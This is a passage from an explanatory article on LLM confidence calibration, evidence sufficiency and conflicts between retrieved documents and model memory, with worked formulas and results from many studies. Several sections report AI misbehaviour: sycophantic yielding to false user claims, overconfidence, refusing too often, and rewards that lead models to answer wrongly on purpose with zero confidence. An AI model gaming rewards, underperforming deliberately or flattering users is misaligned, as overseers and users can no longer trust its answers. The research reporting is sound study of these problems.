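They then sample ten answers from the model in each state and grade them. If four are correct, the training target is a success rate of 0.4. Grading requires the correct answers, which a deployed assistant doesn't have, so the model has to learn to predict the success rate from the evidence alone.

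To obtain that prediction, Li and colleagues ask whether the available information is sufficient and offer two replies, A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". They don't wait for the model to choose. Before a model produces a word, it computes a score for every possible next token, and the scores for A and S, written ℓ(A) and ℓ(S), give the confidence *c*:

*c* = exp(ℓ(A)) / [exp(ℓ(A)) + exp(ℓ(S))]

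If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the confidence is about 0.73. Reading confidence from the scores avoids an ambiguity in verbalized confidence. When a model outputs "80%", it also assigns some probability to the words "80%", and it isn't obvious which number to trust.

Training adjusts a small set of added weights to bring *c* close to the success rate *p*. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

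−*p* log *c* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*).

The loss is especially high for unjustified near-certainty. When *p* is 0.4, a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 2.77 (using natural logarithms), while a confidence of 0.51 gives 0.70. The minimum is 0.67, at a confidence of 0.4. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, but the errors average out over many examples, so they don't bias the confidence.

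### One diagnosis, worked through

In one case from the study, a two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests a blockage, which could have several causes. A biopsy finds none of the expected nerve cells and confirms the diagnosis. Li and colleagues report these figures for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

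| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was almost certain from the start, even though with only the history it named the right disease in just two of ten attempts. After training, its confidence stayed near 50% until the biopsy arrived. If a hospital had let the assistant answer only when its confidence was above 80%, the untrained model would have answered immediately, while the trained model would have asked for more tests.

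The same figures also show how large each part of the error can be when Li and colleagues split it in two. For any one problem, across its evidence states,

mean of (*c* − *p*)² = (mean *c* − mean *p*)² + variance of (*c* − *p*).

The squared term is the error in average confidence, and the variance is the error in how confidence varies. The untrained model's average confidence was 0.988 and its average success rate was 0.60, so the squared term is 0.388², or 0.151. The full calculation below also includes an imaginary model that always states a confidence of 0.60.

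| | Total error | Error in the average | Error in the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.255 | 0.151 | 0.104 |
| After training | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Always 0.60 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.112 |

The untrained model's error in movement was almost as large as that of the imaginary model, which ignores the evidence, so a doctor could learn hardly anything from its confidence about whether the latest test had helped. Lowering the average wouldn't have fixed this. Li and colleagues prove that the sum of the two errors is at most half the amount by which their training loss exceeds its minimum.

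The trained model's confidence dipped from 0.50 to 0.47 when it was given the examination, even though its success rate doubled. But that increase was from two correct answers out of ten to four, which could easily be chance.

### Results on three sets of questions

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE on two medical datasets, MIMIC and MedQA, and on MuSiQue. The MIMIC cases come from real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. The MedQA cases are based on the United States medical licensing exam, and the model has to name the disease without being given options. The table compares SuffiCE with verbalized confidence for the two largest models. It also includes Platt scaling, a low-compute alternative that rescales the untrained model's answer-or-seek confidence to fit the success rates. The Brier scores again compare confidence with success rates.

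| | Brier, verbalized | Brier, rescaled | Brier, SuffiCE | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIMIC**, Kimi K2.6 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| **MIMIC**, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.770 | 0.857 |
| **MedQA**, Kimi K2.6 | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.795 |
| **MedQA**, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.174 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.772 | 0.826 |
| **MuSiQue**, Kimi K2.6 | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.724 | 0.787 |
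| **MuSiQue**, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.203 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.682 | 0.830 |

SuffiCE did better on both measures for every model and every set. Li and colleagues highlight reductions in the Brier score of up to 60%, but that figure compares SuffiCE with the untrained answer-or-seek confidence, which can be badly off. Compared with the rescaled version, the reduction is 5–28%. For Kimi K2.6 on MuSiQue, rescaling alone lowers the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.142, and SuffiCE lowers it only a little further, to 0.134. A developer who only wants a better average could get most of the benefit in that case by rescaling.

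Rescaling can't change the order of the confidences, though, so it can't help an assistant tell an answerable question from an unanswerable one. SuffiCE can help with this, as its higher AUROC shows. When an assistant answered only the tenth of MuSiQue questions on which it was most confident, 68.9% of its answers were correct with SuffiCE, compared with 52.5% with verbalized confidence. That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

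The trained confidence also followed the evidence more closely. After the first two paragraphs of a chain like the one about the arbitrator, where the untrained model had been far too confident, confidence with SuffiCE was 0.16 and the success rate was 0.06. Across all MuSiQue questions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.72 for Qwen3.8-27B with SuffiCE, compared with 0.35 for verbalized confidence. But the size of the changes in trained confidence was still off by 24 percentage points on average, down from 40 for verbalized confidence.

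Practice with incomplete evidence seems to have made the difference. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete cases, it learned which questions were hard but did worse on every measure than when trained on the full range of evidence states, even with the same number of training steps. On MIMIC, for instance, its Brier score was 0.130 rather than 0.098.

### New questions, other models and the role of memory

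A shop or hospital would want to train such a judge once and use it on many kinds of question, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on MIMIC and tested it on MedQA, which is also medical. The Brier score fell from 0.268 to 0.189, about half the improvement from training on MedQA. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose only from 0.37 to 0.40, whereas training on MedQA raised it to 0.63. The model had apparently learned to be less overconfident in general, but not to recognize decisive evidence in a new setting. A developer would probably need graded examples from the assistant's own field.

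One model can judge whether another has enough evidence to answer. Qwen3.8-27B, trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted them at least as accurately as Kimi K2.6 did after the same training, measured by Brier score. Qwen saw only the evidence and how often Kimi had succeeded, not Kimi's answers. A developer could therefore train an open model to judge when a commercial model has enough evidence, even if the commercial model doesn't reveal its token probabilities. Smaller judges were less accurate, and one with 4 billion parameters was much worse.

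Li and colleagues prepared every evidence state in advance, so it is still unclear how well the method works when an assistant chooses its own searches or tests. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning. A model that can reason before judging its evidence might notice a missing link without special training, or might reason its way to an answer the evidence doesn't support.

The most important limitation for an assistant meant to rely on its context is how sufficiency is defined. On MuSiQue, Li and colleagues tell the model to use its own knowledge as well as the supplied text, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Their results suggest that this matters, because models given two of the three necessary paragraphs often succeeded if one of them was the final paragraph, presumably by supplying or guessing the missing link. Joren and colleagues' definition would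 count many of those contexts as insufficient, since a reader couldn't work out the answer from the text.

The choice between the two measures therefore depends on the rule. Under the combined rule, the assistant should answer whenever it is likely to be right, and the success rate estimates that likelihood. An assistant that remembers the chain's 30-day policy and is usually right about such things should get a high score even with no policy in its context. Under the context-only rule, that high score would be a mistake, and the developer needs a judgement about the text itself. The two measures also differ when the shop's uploaded policy is out of date. A rater that looks only at the text will correctly find it sufficient for the answer "60 days". A model trained on success rates could learn to give such documents lower scores, but only if its training included outdated policies and someone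 had graded the answers against the current ones.

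## When the evidence is wrong or contradicts memory

A document can contain a complete answer and still be wrong, like the shop's outdated policy. An assistant that always follows its context is only as accurate as its sources. If one in five documents gives a wrong answer, the assistant will be wrong about one time in five however carefully it reads them, so it should be no more than about 80% confident.

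An assistant given enough false documents answers less accurately than it would from memory alone. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, gave GPT-3.5 five retrieved documents per question and replaced the correct answer in some of them with a random name of the same kind. GPT-3.5 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly from memory and 53.2% with unaltered documents. When a quarter of the documents were false, its score fell to 37.8%, so retrieval barely helped. When 35% were false, it scored 24.2%, well below its score from memory. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the trade-off applies to newer ones too, because a model that knows more answers from memory can lose more of them if it follows false documents just as readily.

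### How a conflict experiment works

To study these conflicts, researchers usually create them, as Kim and colleagues did with their altered passages. They ask a model a question from memory, then ask it again with a document in which they have changed the answer. (A similar substitution can test whether a cited source produced an answer.)

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation in adults. The reference document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The researchers then showed the model several versions of the document.

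| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its remembered answer when given the genuine document, but it was just as easily persuaded by the document with a dose 50% higher. Across all the questions, models adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from the truth or when they had given their own answer a higher probability. Both tendencies are sensible, but they offer little protection against plausible false answers.

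GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time when the document was wrong and its memory was right, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. But the two models were about equally likely to adopt the correct answer when the document was right and their memory was wrong, each doing so about 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They had the model answer with and without the document and kept the answer it gave the higher probability, after adjusting for probabilities being higher when a document is present. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also wrongly kept its remembered answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. The test contains far more false documents than an assistant would normally encounter, so the remedy might help less in ordinary use.

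In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) instead scored models as correct when they followed false evidence. They had a language model write passages with invented evidence for wrong answers to school science questions. In one passage, wood floats because it is magnetic. They told each model to use only the passage, so "magnetic" counted as correct and "buoyant" as wrong. GPT-4o gave the scientifically correct answer 96.3% of the time without a passage, but gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time with one. The two figures use different answer keys, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o forgot any science. It presumably gave the true answer in many of the cases that counted as failures.

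A model that ignores false documents could thus do well on one test and badly on the other. A score for handling conflicts is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers told the model to do and which answer they counted as right.

How researchers alter the text also matters. Swapping a single name can leave clues that something is wrong, while rewriting the whole passage can move the evidence or change the reasoning that the question requires. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for the second problem and uses the same templates for its factual and fictitious documents, so that only the facts differ.

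### Results on newer models

Newer models still readily follow false text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came after one unsourced false sentence, such as a claim that the wrong person had directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

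In a version that also reminded the models of their earlier answers, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 98.2% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain the false answers. But the models could reasonably read a lone sentence before a question as something to assume, as in a logic puzzle, so these rates may overstate how readily they would believe a web page.

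The instructions mattered much more than how well known the fact was. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge. With this instruction, Claude gave the false answer 7.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.1%. The instruction worked less well on two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick (50.6%) and DeepSeek V3 (70.8%).

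Longer passages can be harder to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified answers that a model gave consistently, then showed it passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory alone, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

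GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When it had to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its memory. Models can therefore trust documents too much in some cases and too little in others. However, Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from questions with more than one acceptable answer, so although GPT-5.2 disobeyed the instruction when it switched answers, its new answer was often defensible.

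Models may be least likely to accept new evidence on the subjects where they most need it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted their resistance more consistently than the popularity of its subject did. An assistant that remembers a store's return window from last year may therefore keep giving it even when the new one is in its context.

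### Confidence when passages disagree

An assistant that can't tell which source is right could at least lower its confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested whether four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do this. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. This measure is called expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero. With passages from ordinary search methods, every model's average error was above 0.4.

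To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, calibration worsened the most, yet the models' stated confidence stayed about the same. When the added passages were irrelevant, or related but uninformative, average confidence rose. The models apparently treated more text as more evidence, whatever it contained.

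Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should behave instead:

- If any passage supports a false answer, the model should give the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages.
- Irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

A deployed model can't apply the first rule as written because false passages aren't labeled. Instead, it has to treat disagreement between passages as a sign that one of them may be false.

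To train models on these rules, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading and unhelpful passages. They built groups of three passages in which the correct passage appeared with a contradictory one, with only unhelpful ones, or not at all. The model being trained then produced several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and whether the group pointed to one answer, then gave its own answer and its confidence.

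The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the relevant rule. From the remaining responses to each question, they kept the one whose confidence best matched the outcome, ideally 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. After balancing the three kinds of group, they had about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning. A weakness of this selection is that it favours a response that claimed 100% confidence and happened to be right over one whose 60% confidence reflected its real chance of being right. SuffiCE avoids this by training towards the success rate over ten answers.

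The table gives averages over the four models and four sets of questions.

| | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| The three rules in the prompt, no training | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Full NOVA training | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Full training cut the error by 10.9 percentage points with three passages and by 8.0 points with five. With passages from a real search system, the error was 39% lower than with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced the error about half as much as full training, but made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answers and confidences without the reasoning did not reduce the error on average, which suggests that practice in judging passages mattered.

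An error of 0.30 is still large. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the level above which calibration is unsatisfactory. They didn't test larger models, whose memories would be a better fallback.

### When to prefer memory and when to prefer the source

Under Kim and colleagues' combined rule, the model follows the supplied text in a conflict, which suits their assumption that the text is correct. Liu and colleagues assume that the model can't tell which passage is correct, so they want it to fall back on memory instead.

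A little probability shows when each rule works. Let *m* be the chance that the model's memory is right and *s* the chance that the source is right, before comparing them. Suppose that they disagree, that one of the two must be right, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the source is right is then

*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *s*)].

The assistant should follow the source if *s* is greater than *m*. Here are four situations with invented but reasonable figures.

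| Situation | Memory right (*m*) | Source right (*s*) | Source right, given the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | 0.50 | 0.95 | 95% |
| A recent event | 0.10 | 0.90 | 99% |
| A settled scientific fact | 0.99 | 0.90 | 8% |
| A page of unknown origin, on a half-known fact | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50% |

For a company's policy, the assistant should nearly always trust the source over its memory, because the company sets its own terms. Memory is useful only for noticing that the document may be old. For a recent event, the assistant's memory may contain nothing relevant. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the news, it answered 8.8% of the questions correctly without the article and 97.1% with it.

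When a page contradicts a settled scientific fact, the model should normally keep its own answer, because the page is more likely to be mistaken, satirical or fictional than correct. But if the user wants to know what the page claims, the model should report the claim. For example, if a student asks why wood floats according to a passage, the model should say that the passage attributes it to magnetism, and preferably add that this is false.

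When a page of unknown origin contradicts the assistant's memory, the assistant shouldn't automatically favor either one. If the fact is well known, it should trust its memory. If it only half remembers the fact, it should lower its confidence and look for a second source, ideally one that didn't copy from the first.

The formula also shows a flaw in the rule of falling back on memory. Liu and colleagues would return the model to the confidence it had before it saw any passage, which is 60% in the last row. But the contradiction is evidence against the remembered answer, so the model's confidence should drop to 50%, even if it keeps that answer. Even for the scientific fact, confidence should drop from 99% to 92%.

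When documents contradict each other about a private fact, such as how much food a company wasted last quarter, a model can't use its memory to tell which is right. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test from 568 invented company facts of this kind. The model receives one correct document along with others that are outdated, false or off topic. The outdated documents read as if they were current, with no label such as "archived". A sufficiency check can exclude the off-topic documents but not the outdated ones.

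The researchers' remedy generates each word by favouring the document that seems most sufficient and gives the most confident prediction of the next word, and by steering away from a weaker document. It gave the best result in 28 of 30 comparisons. However, the researchers left each document's date out of the model's input unless the text mentioned it. A shop can do better by giving the assistant each policy's date and removing policies the shop has replaced.

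### Five ways of abstaining

An assistant could also decline whenever the evidence looks wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and questions from two standard sets. Each question came with five passages in one of four conditions:

- **Supportive:** every passage is a correct one.
- **Degraded:** three are correct and two look relevant but lack the answer.
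- **Missing:** all five look relevant but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer and the other four contain no answer.

One misleading passage was about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". It was identical to the original passage except that it named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn.

The simplest of the five policies gave the model no advice about abstaining. The second told it to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and the third also asked it to reason step by step about this first. The last two policies had the model answer a second time from memory, without any passages. The conflict check abstained if the two answers differed, and the passage check abstained if a separate model found a passage that contradicted the remembered answer. Both checks ignored the remembered answer if the model was less than 50% confident in it.

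The table gives the percentage of questions answered, averaged over the models and question sets. An ideal policy would score 100 in the first two columns and zero in the last two.

| Policy | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 91.7 | 91.4 | 6.2 | 58.2 |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 79.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 | 41.6 |
| Reason first, then decide | 78.5 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
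| Conflict check | 33.4 | 32.9 | 0.1 | 13.3 |
| Passage check | 54.7 | 41.3 | 0.2 | 14.0 |

A simple instruction almost eliminated answers when the evidence was missing, but the models still answered 41.6% of the misleading questions. Of those answers, 63% gave the planted name and only 3% were correct. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference because it checked only whether the passage contained enough information to answer, and the altered passage does.

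The two checks caught many more misleading passages but rejected a lot of good evidence. Among questions that a model had shown it could answer from supportive passages, the conflict check made it abstain on 49.8% and the passage check on 31.0%. This is probably because the models remembered very little. Without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition, so when memory and a passage disagreed, the memory was often wrong. The checks also fail when the memory and the passage contain the same mistake. A larger model with a better memory might benefit more from the checks, but Setiawan didn't test one.

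The scoring is also rather strict. Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading question as a failure, even a correct one. But the first three policies required the models to answer only from the context, and a model that answers "Anne Archer" has done so. The scoring is reasonable for testing whether models notice unreliable evidence, but it means a developer can't expect an assistant to follow the context-only rule and also catch errors in the context. If accuracy matters, something other than the assistant has to check the documents.

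That check matters even more when someone plants a false document. Search systems generally rank pages by relevance, and a well-written false page can be as relevant as a true one. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting who can add documents, recording where each one came from and requiring independent sources for important claims. Several copies of the same page should count as one source. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models rely on it more.

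### What the user asserts

A user's own statements are also part of the context. If the customer writes, "The shop gives you 60 days," that is evidence, but it is usually weaker than the shop's policy, since the customer may misremember or want it to be true. The strength of a user's statement also depends on its subject. The customer is probably the best available source on when they bought the jacket, a weaker one on the shop's terms and a very weak one on settled science.

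The reasoning about odds for documents also applies to customers' claims. If the assistant is 20% confident in 60 days, the odds are 1 to 4. If customers are twice as likely to mention 60 days when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 1 to 2 and confidence rises to 33%. But a customer who bought the jacket 45 days ago has a reason to say "60 days" whether or not it is true, so that customer's claim should change the assistant's confidence less.

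Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with users because they want agreement. It can produce the same answer as honest updating, so telling them apart requires checking what caused the assistant to change its answer. A photo of a sign in the shop should raise the assistant's confidence in the 60-day figure, but the user's irritation or repetition should not. Another test is to attribute the same claim to a stranger. If the assistant believes the user more, even though the user is in no better position to know, it is flattering the user.

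Sun and colleagues note that models tend to confirm whatever a yes-or-no question suggests, so they counted something as a model's own view only if the model gave the same answer to several wordings of the question and also rejected the alternative.

The false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's experiment resemble user assertions because they appeared in the user's message without a source. In one version, the model answered the question first, and the user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false claim. Claude switched to the false claim 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Both adopted it less often than when they had not yet answered. The rates were 71.7% and 71.0% for the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia views, and about 95% for the most obscure third.

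It makes sense for a model to yield less on well-known subjects, where its memory is more reliable, but yielding to one unsupported sentence over 70% of the time is still far too often. Whether the model has already answered shouldn't matter, since repeating what it remembers adds no evidence. The mention of a new source may also have affected the results, though. The experiment can't show how much of the switching was flattery, because it never attributed the same claim to anyone else.

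An assistant can use a claim without endorsing it. If the customer says that the shop allows 60 days and the assistant can't see the policy, it can reply, "If that's right, you still have 15 days left, but I can't see the policy, so check your receipt." The customer gets a useful answer and can see that it depends on their own claim. To contradict the customer, the assistant would need evidence that it doesn't have.

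## Stating confidence in numbers and words

An assistant that can't confirm a return window can still tell the customer how sure it is. If the assistant is well calibrated, "30 days, and I'm 70% sure" is more useful than "30 days" alone.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, had models return an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 together. Another way is to let the model answer, then show it the question and its answer and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) does this, and also asks for the model's confidence before it answers, with the instruction "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence".

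As Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALIBER*, confidence stated before answering estimates how often the model would succeed over many attempts at the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right. Suppose an assistant correctly works out the last day for returning a jacket in seven attempts out of ten. It should state 70% confidence before answering, but much less afterwards if its working treats March as having 30 days.

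*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's confidence before it answers with its confidence afterward, and finds that the later number is usually a little more accurate, with the largest gain in mathematics. The earlier number is much faster to get. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), software reads a confidence from the model in 25 to 44 milliseconds, before the model writes anything, while a confidence based on the finished response takes tens to hundreds of seconds. An assistant could use the early number to decide whether to run a search.

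Developers can also estimate confidence without asking the model to state it. One method uses token probability, which is how likely the model was to produce the words it wrote. This probability depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a model divides its probability between "30 days" and "one month", each answer looks doubtful even if the model would hardly ever give a different period. Developers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. This method can count differently worded answers as the same, but it takes many responses, and a model that has learned last year's policy may give the outdated answer "60 days" every time.

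In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) combined the two methods. They had open models of up to 12 billion parameters choose between completions of a factual statement, such as one about the country where someone died, in five wordings. They then averaged the model's probability for the chosen answer across the wordings, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a Brier score of 0.076, compared with 0.130 from a single wording. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because when the wordings led to different answers, they kept the least confident answer.

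ffrench-Constant and colleagues recount some of the earlier work on asking models how confident they are. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed that training can teach a model to express its uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that asking a model for a probability can give a useful estimate, even if a developer can't see inside the model. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

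*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. The assistant versions were significantly worse calibrated than the base models for all three ways of asking.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning might give a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by stating it honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a remedy called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which subtracts the squared error of the confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the reward as

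*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one −*c*². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *p*)*c*² = 2*pc* − *c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*, so the assistant earns the highest reward by stating its confidence honestly. Here are the rewards when the true chance is 0.7.

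| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were just the size of the gap between *c* and *z*, the average reward in this example would be 0.4*c*, which is highest when the model claims certainty.

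The *z* at the front of the formula also rewards a model for giving the answer most likely to be right, because an honest model then scores *p*² on average. Without the *z*, an honest model would average −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.21 at a true chance of 0.7, and it could avoid that loss by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

### Averaging over users' tolerance for mistakes

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same reward from a different starting point. They imagine a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least *t*. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 80%, a wrong answer scores −4. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then scores −0.5 on average, so the model should abstain, while one with a 90% chance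 scores 0.5.

The researchers first put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. They then dropped the threshold from the prompt and had the model always give an answer and a confidence *c*. For any threshold *t*, software can accept the answer if *c* is at least *t* and treat it as an abstention otherwise.

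To get a single reward, they rescaled the scores to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention, which keeps the break-even point at *t*, and then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The model answers at thresholds up to *c* and abstains above it, so abstentions contribute *c* − *c*² to the average. A right answer therefore scores *c* + (*c* − *c*²) = 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one scores −*c* + (*c* − *c*²) = −*c*².

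RLCR uses exactly these rewards. Its squared-error reward therefore suits users whose thresholds are spread evenly, from people who welcome a guess to people who want near-certainty. A developer with mostly cautious users could give the high thresholds more weight.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. It solved 39.5% of them, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against GPT-5's 0.71. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70.

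They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects, and note that the model's calibration error on SimpleQA was close to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this is a low standard. The model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.341, while stating 5.8% confidence every time would have achieved a better score of about 0.05.

An assistant's reply often contains several claims, and a single confidence number for the whole reply doesn't show which one is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, rewarding them only on the final answer. If training multiplies the steps' confidences together, ten steps at 80% imply 11% for the whole answer. That total may be about right even if every step's number is too high. Using the lowest step's number for the whole answer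 gave better results for individual steps, because it encourages the model to give low confidence to the weakest step.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

A small change to the reward can remove the incentive to answer well. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derived the conditions under which a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. They trained small models with some rewards that met these conditions and some that didn't. Most experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B, and some used Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B.

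One set of questions came from HotpotQA, which supplies sources for the model to answer from, but the researchers removed two sources at random. If a missing source was relevant, the model had to rely on memory. The table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy after training, in percent.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
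| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the squared error counts double, an honest answer earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative if *p* is below 0.5. The model then earns more by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and raises this break-even point to about 0.65. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions under both scores. Accuracy on those questions was 54% lower with the doubled error and 90% lower with the logarithmic score than with the correctness-only reward, compared with 16% and 68% lower on the easy questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

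The formulas are worse at predicting how much damage a bad reward will do. Doubling the squared error barely affected accuracy on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero on another set, DeepMath. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee success. A reward that combines the squared and logarithmic scores meets them, but accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% with that reward and 53.1% with a reward for correctness alone.

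Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that keep honesty optimal but penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, or the reverse. In most cases, the trained models leaned towards the error that the reward penalized less. A developer of a medical assistant could reasonably choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

### Models that hardly ever state a low number

Even a well-designed reward works only on confidences that the model states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high even for wrong answers. The researchers prove that the amount reinforcement learning can adjust each confidence level is limited by how often the model states it. A model that almost always states 95% therefore gets little training in stating 40%.

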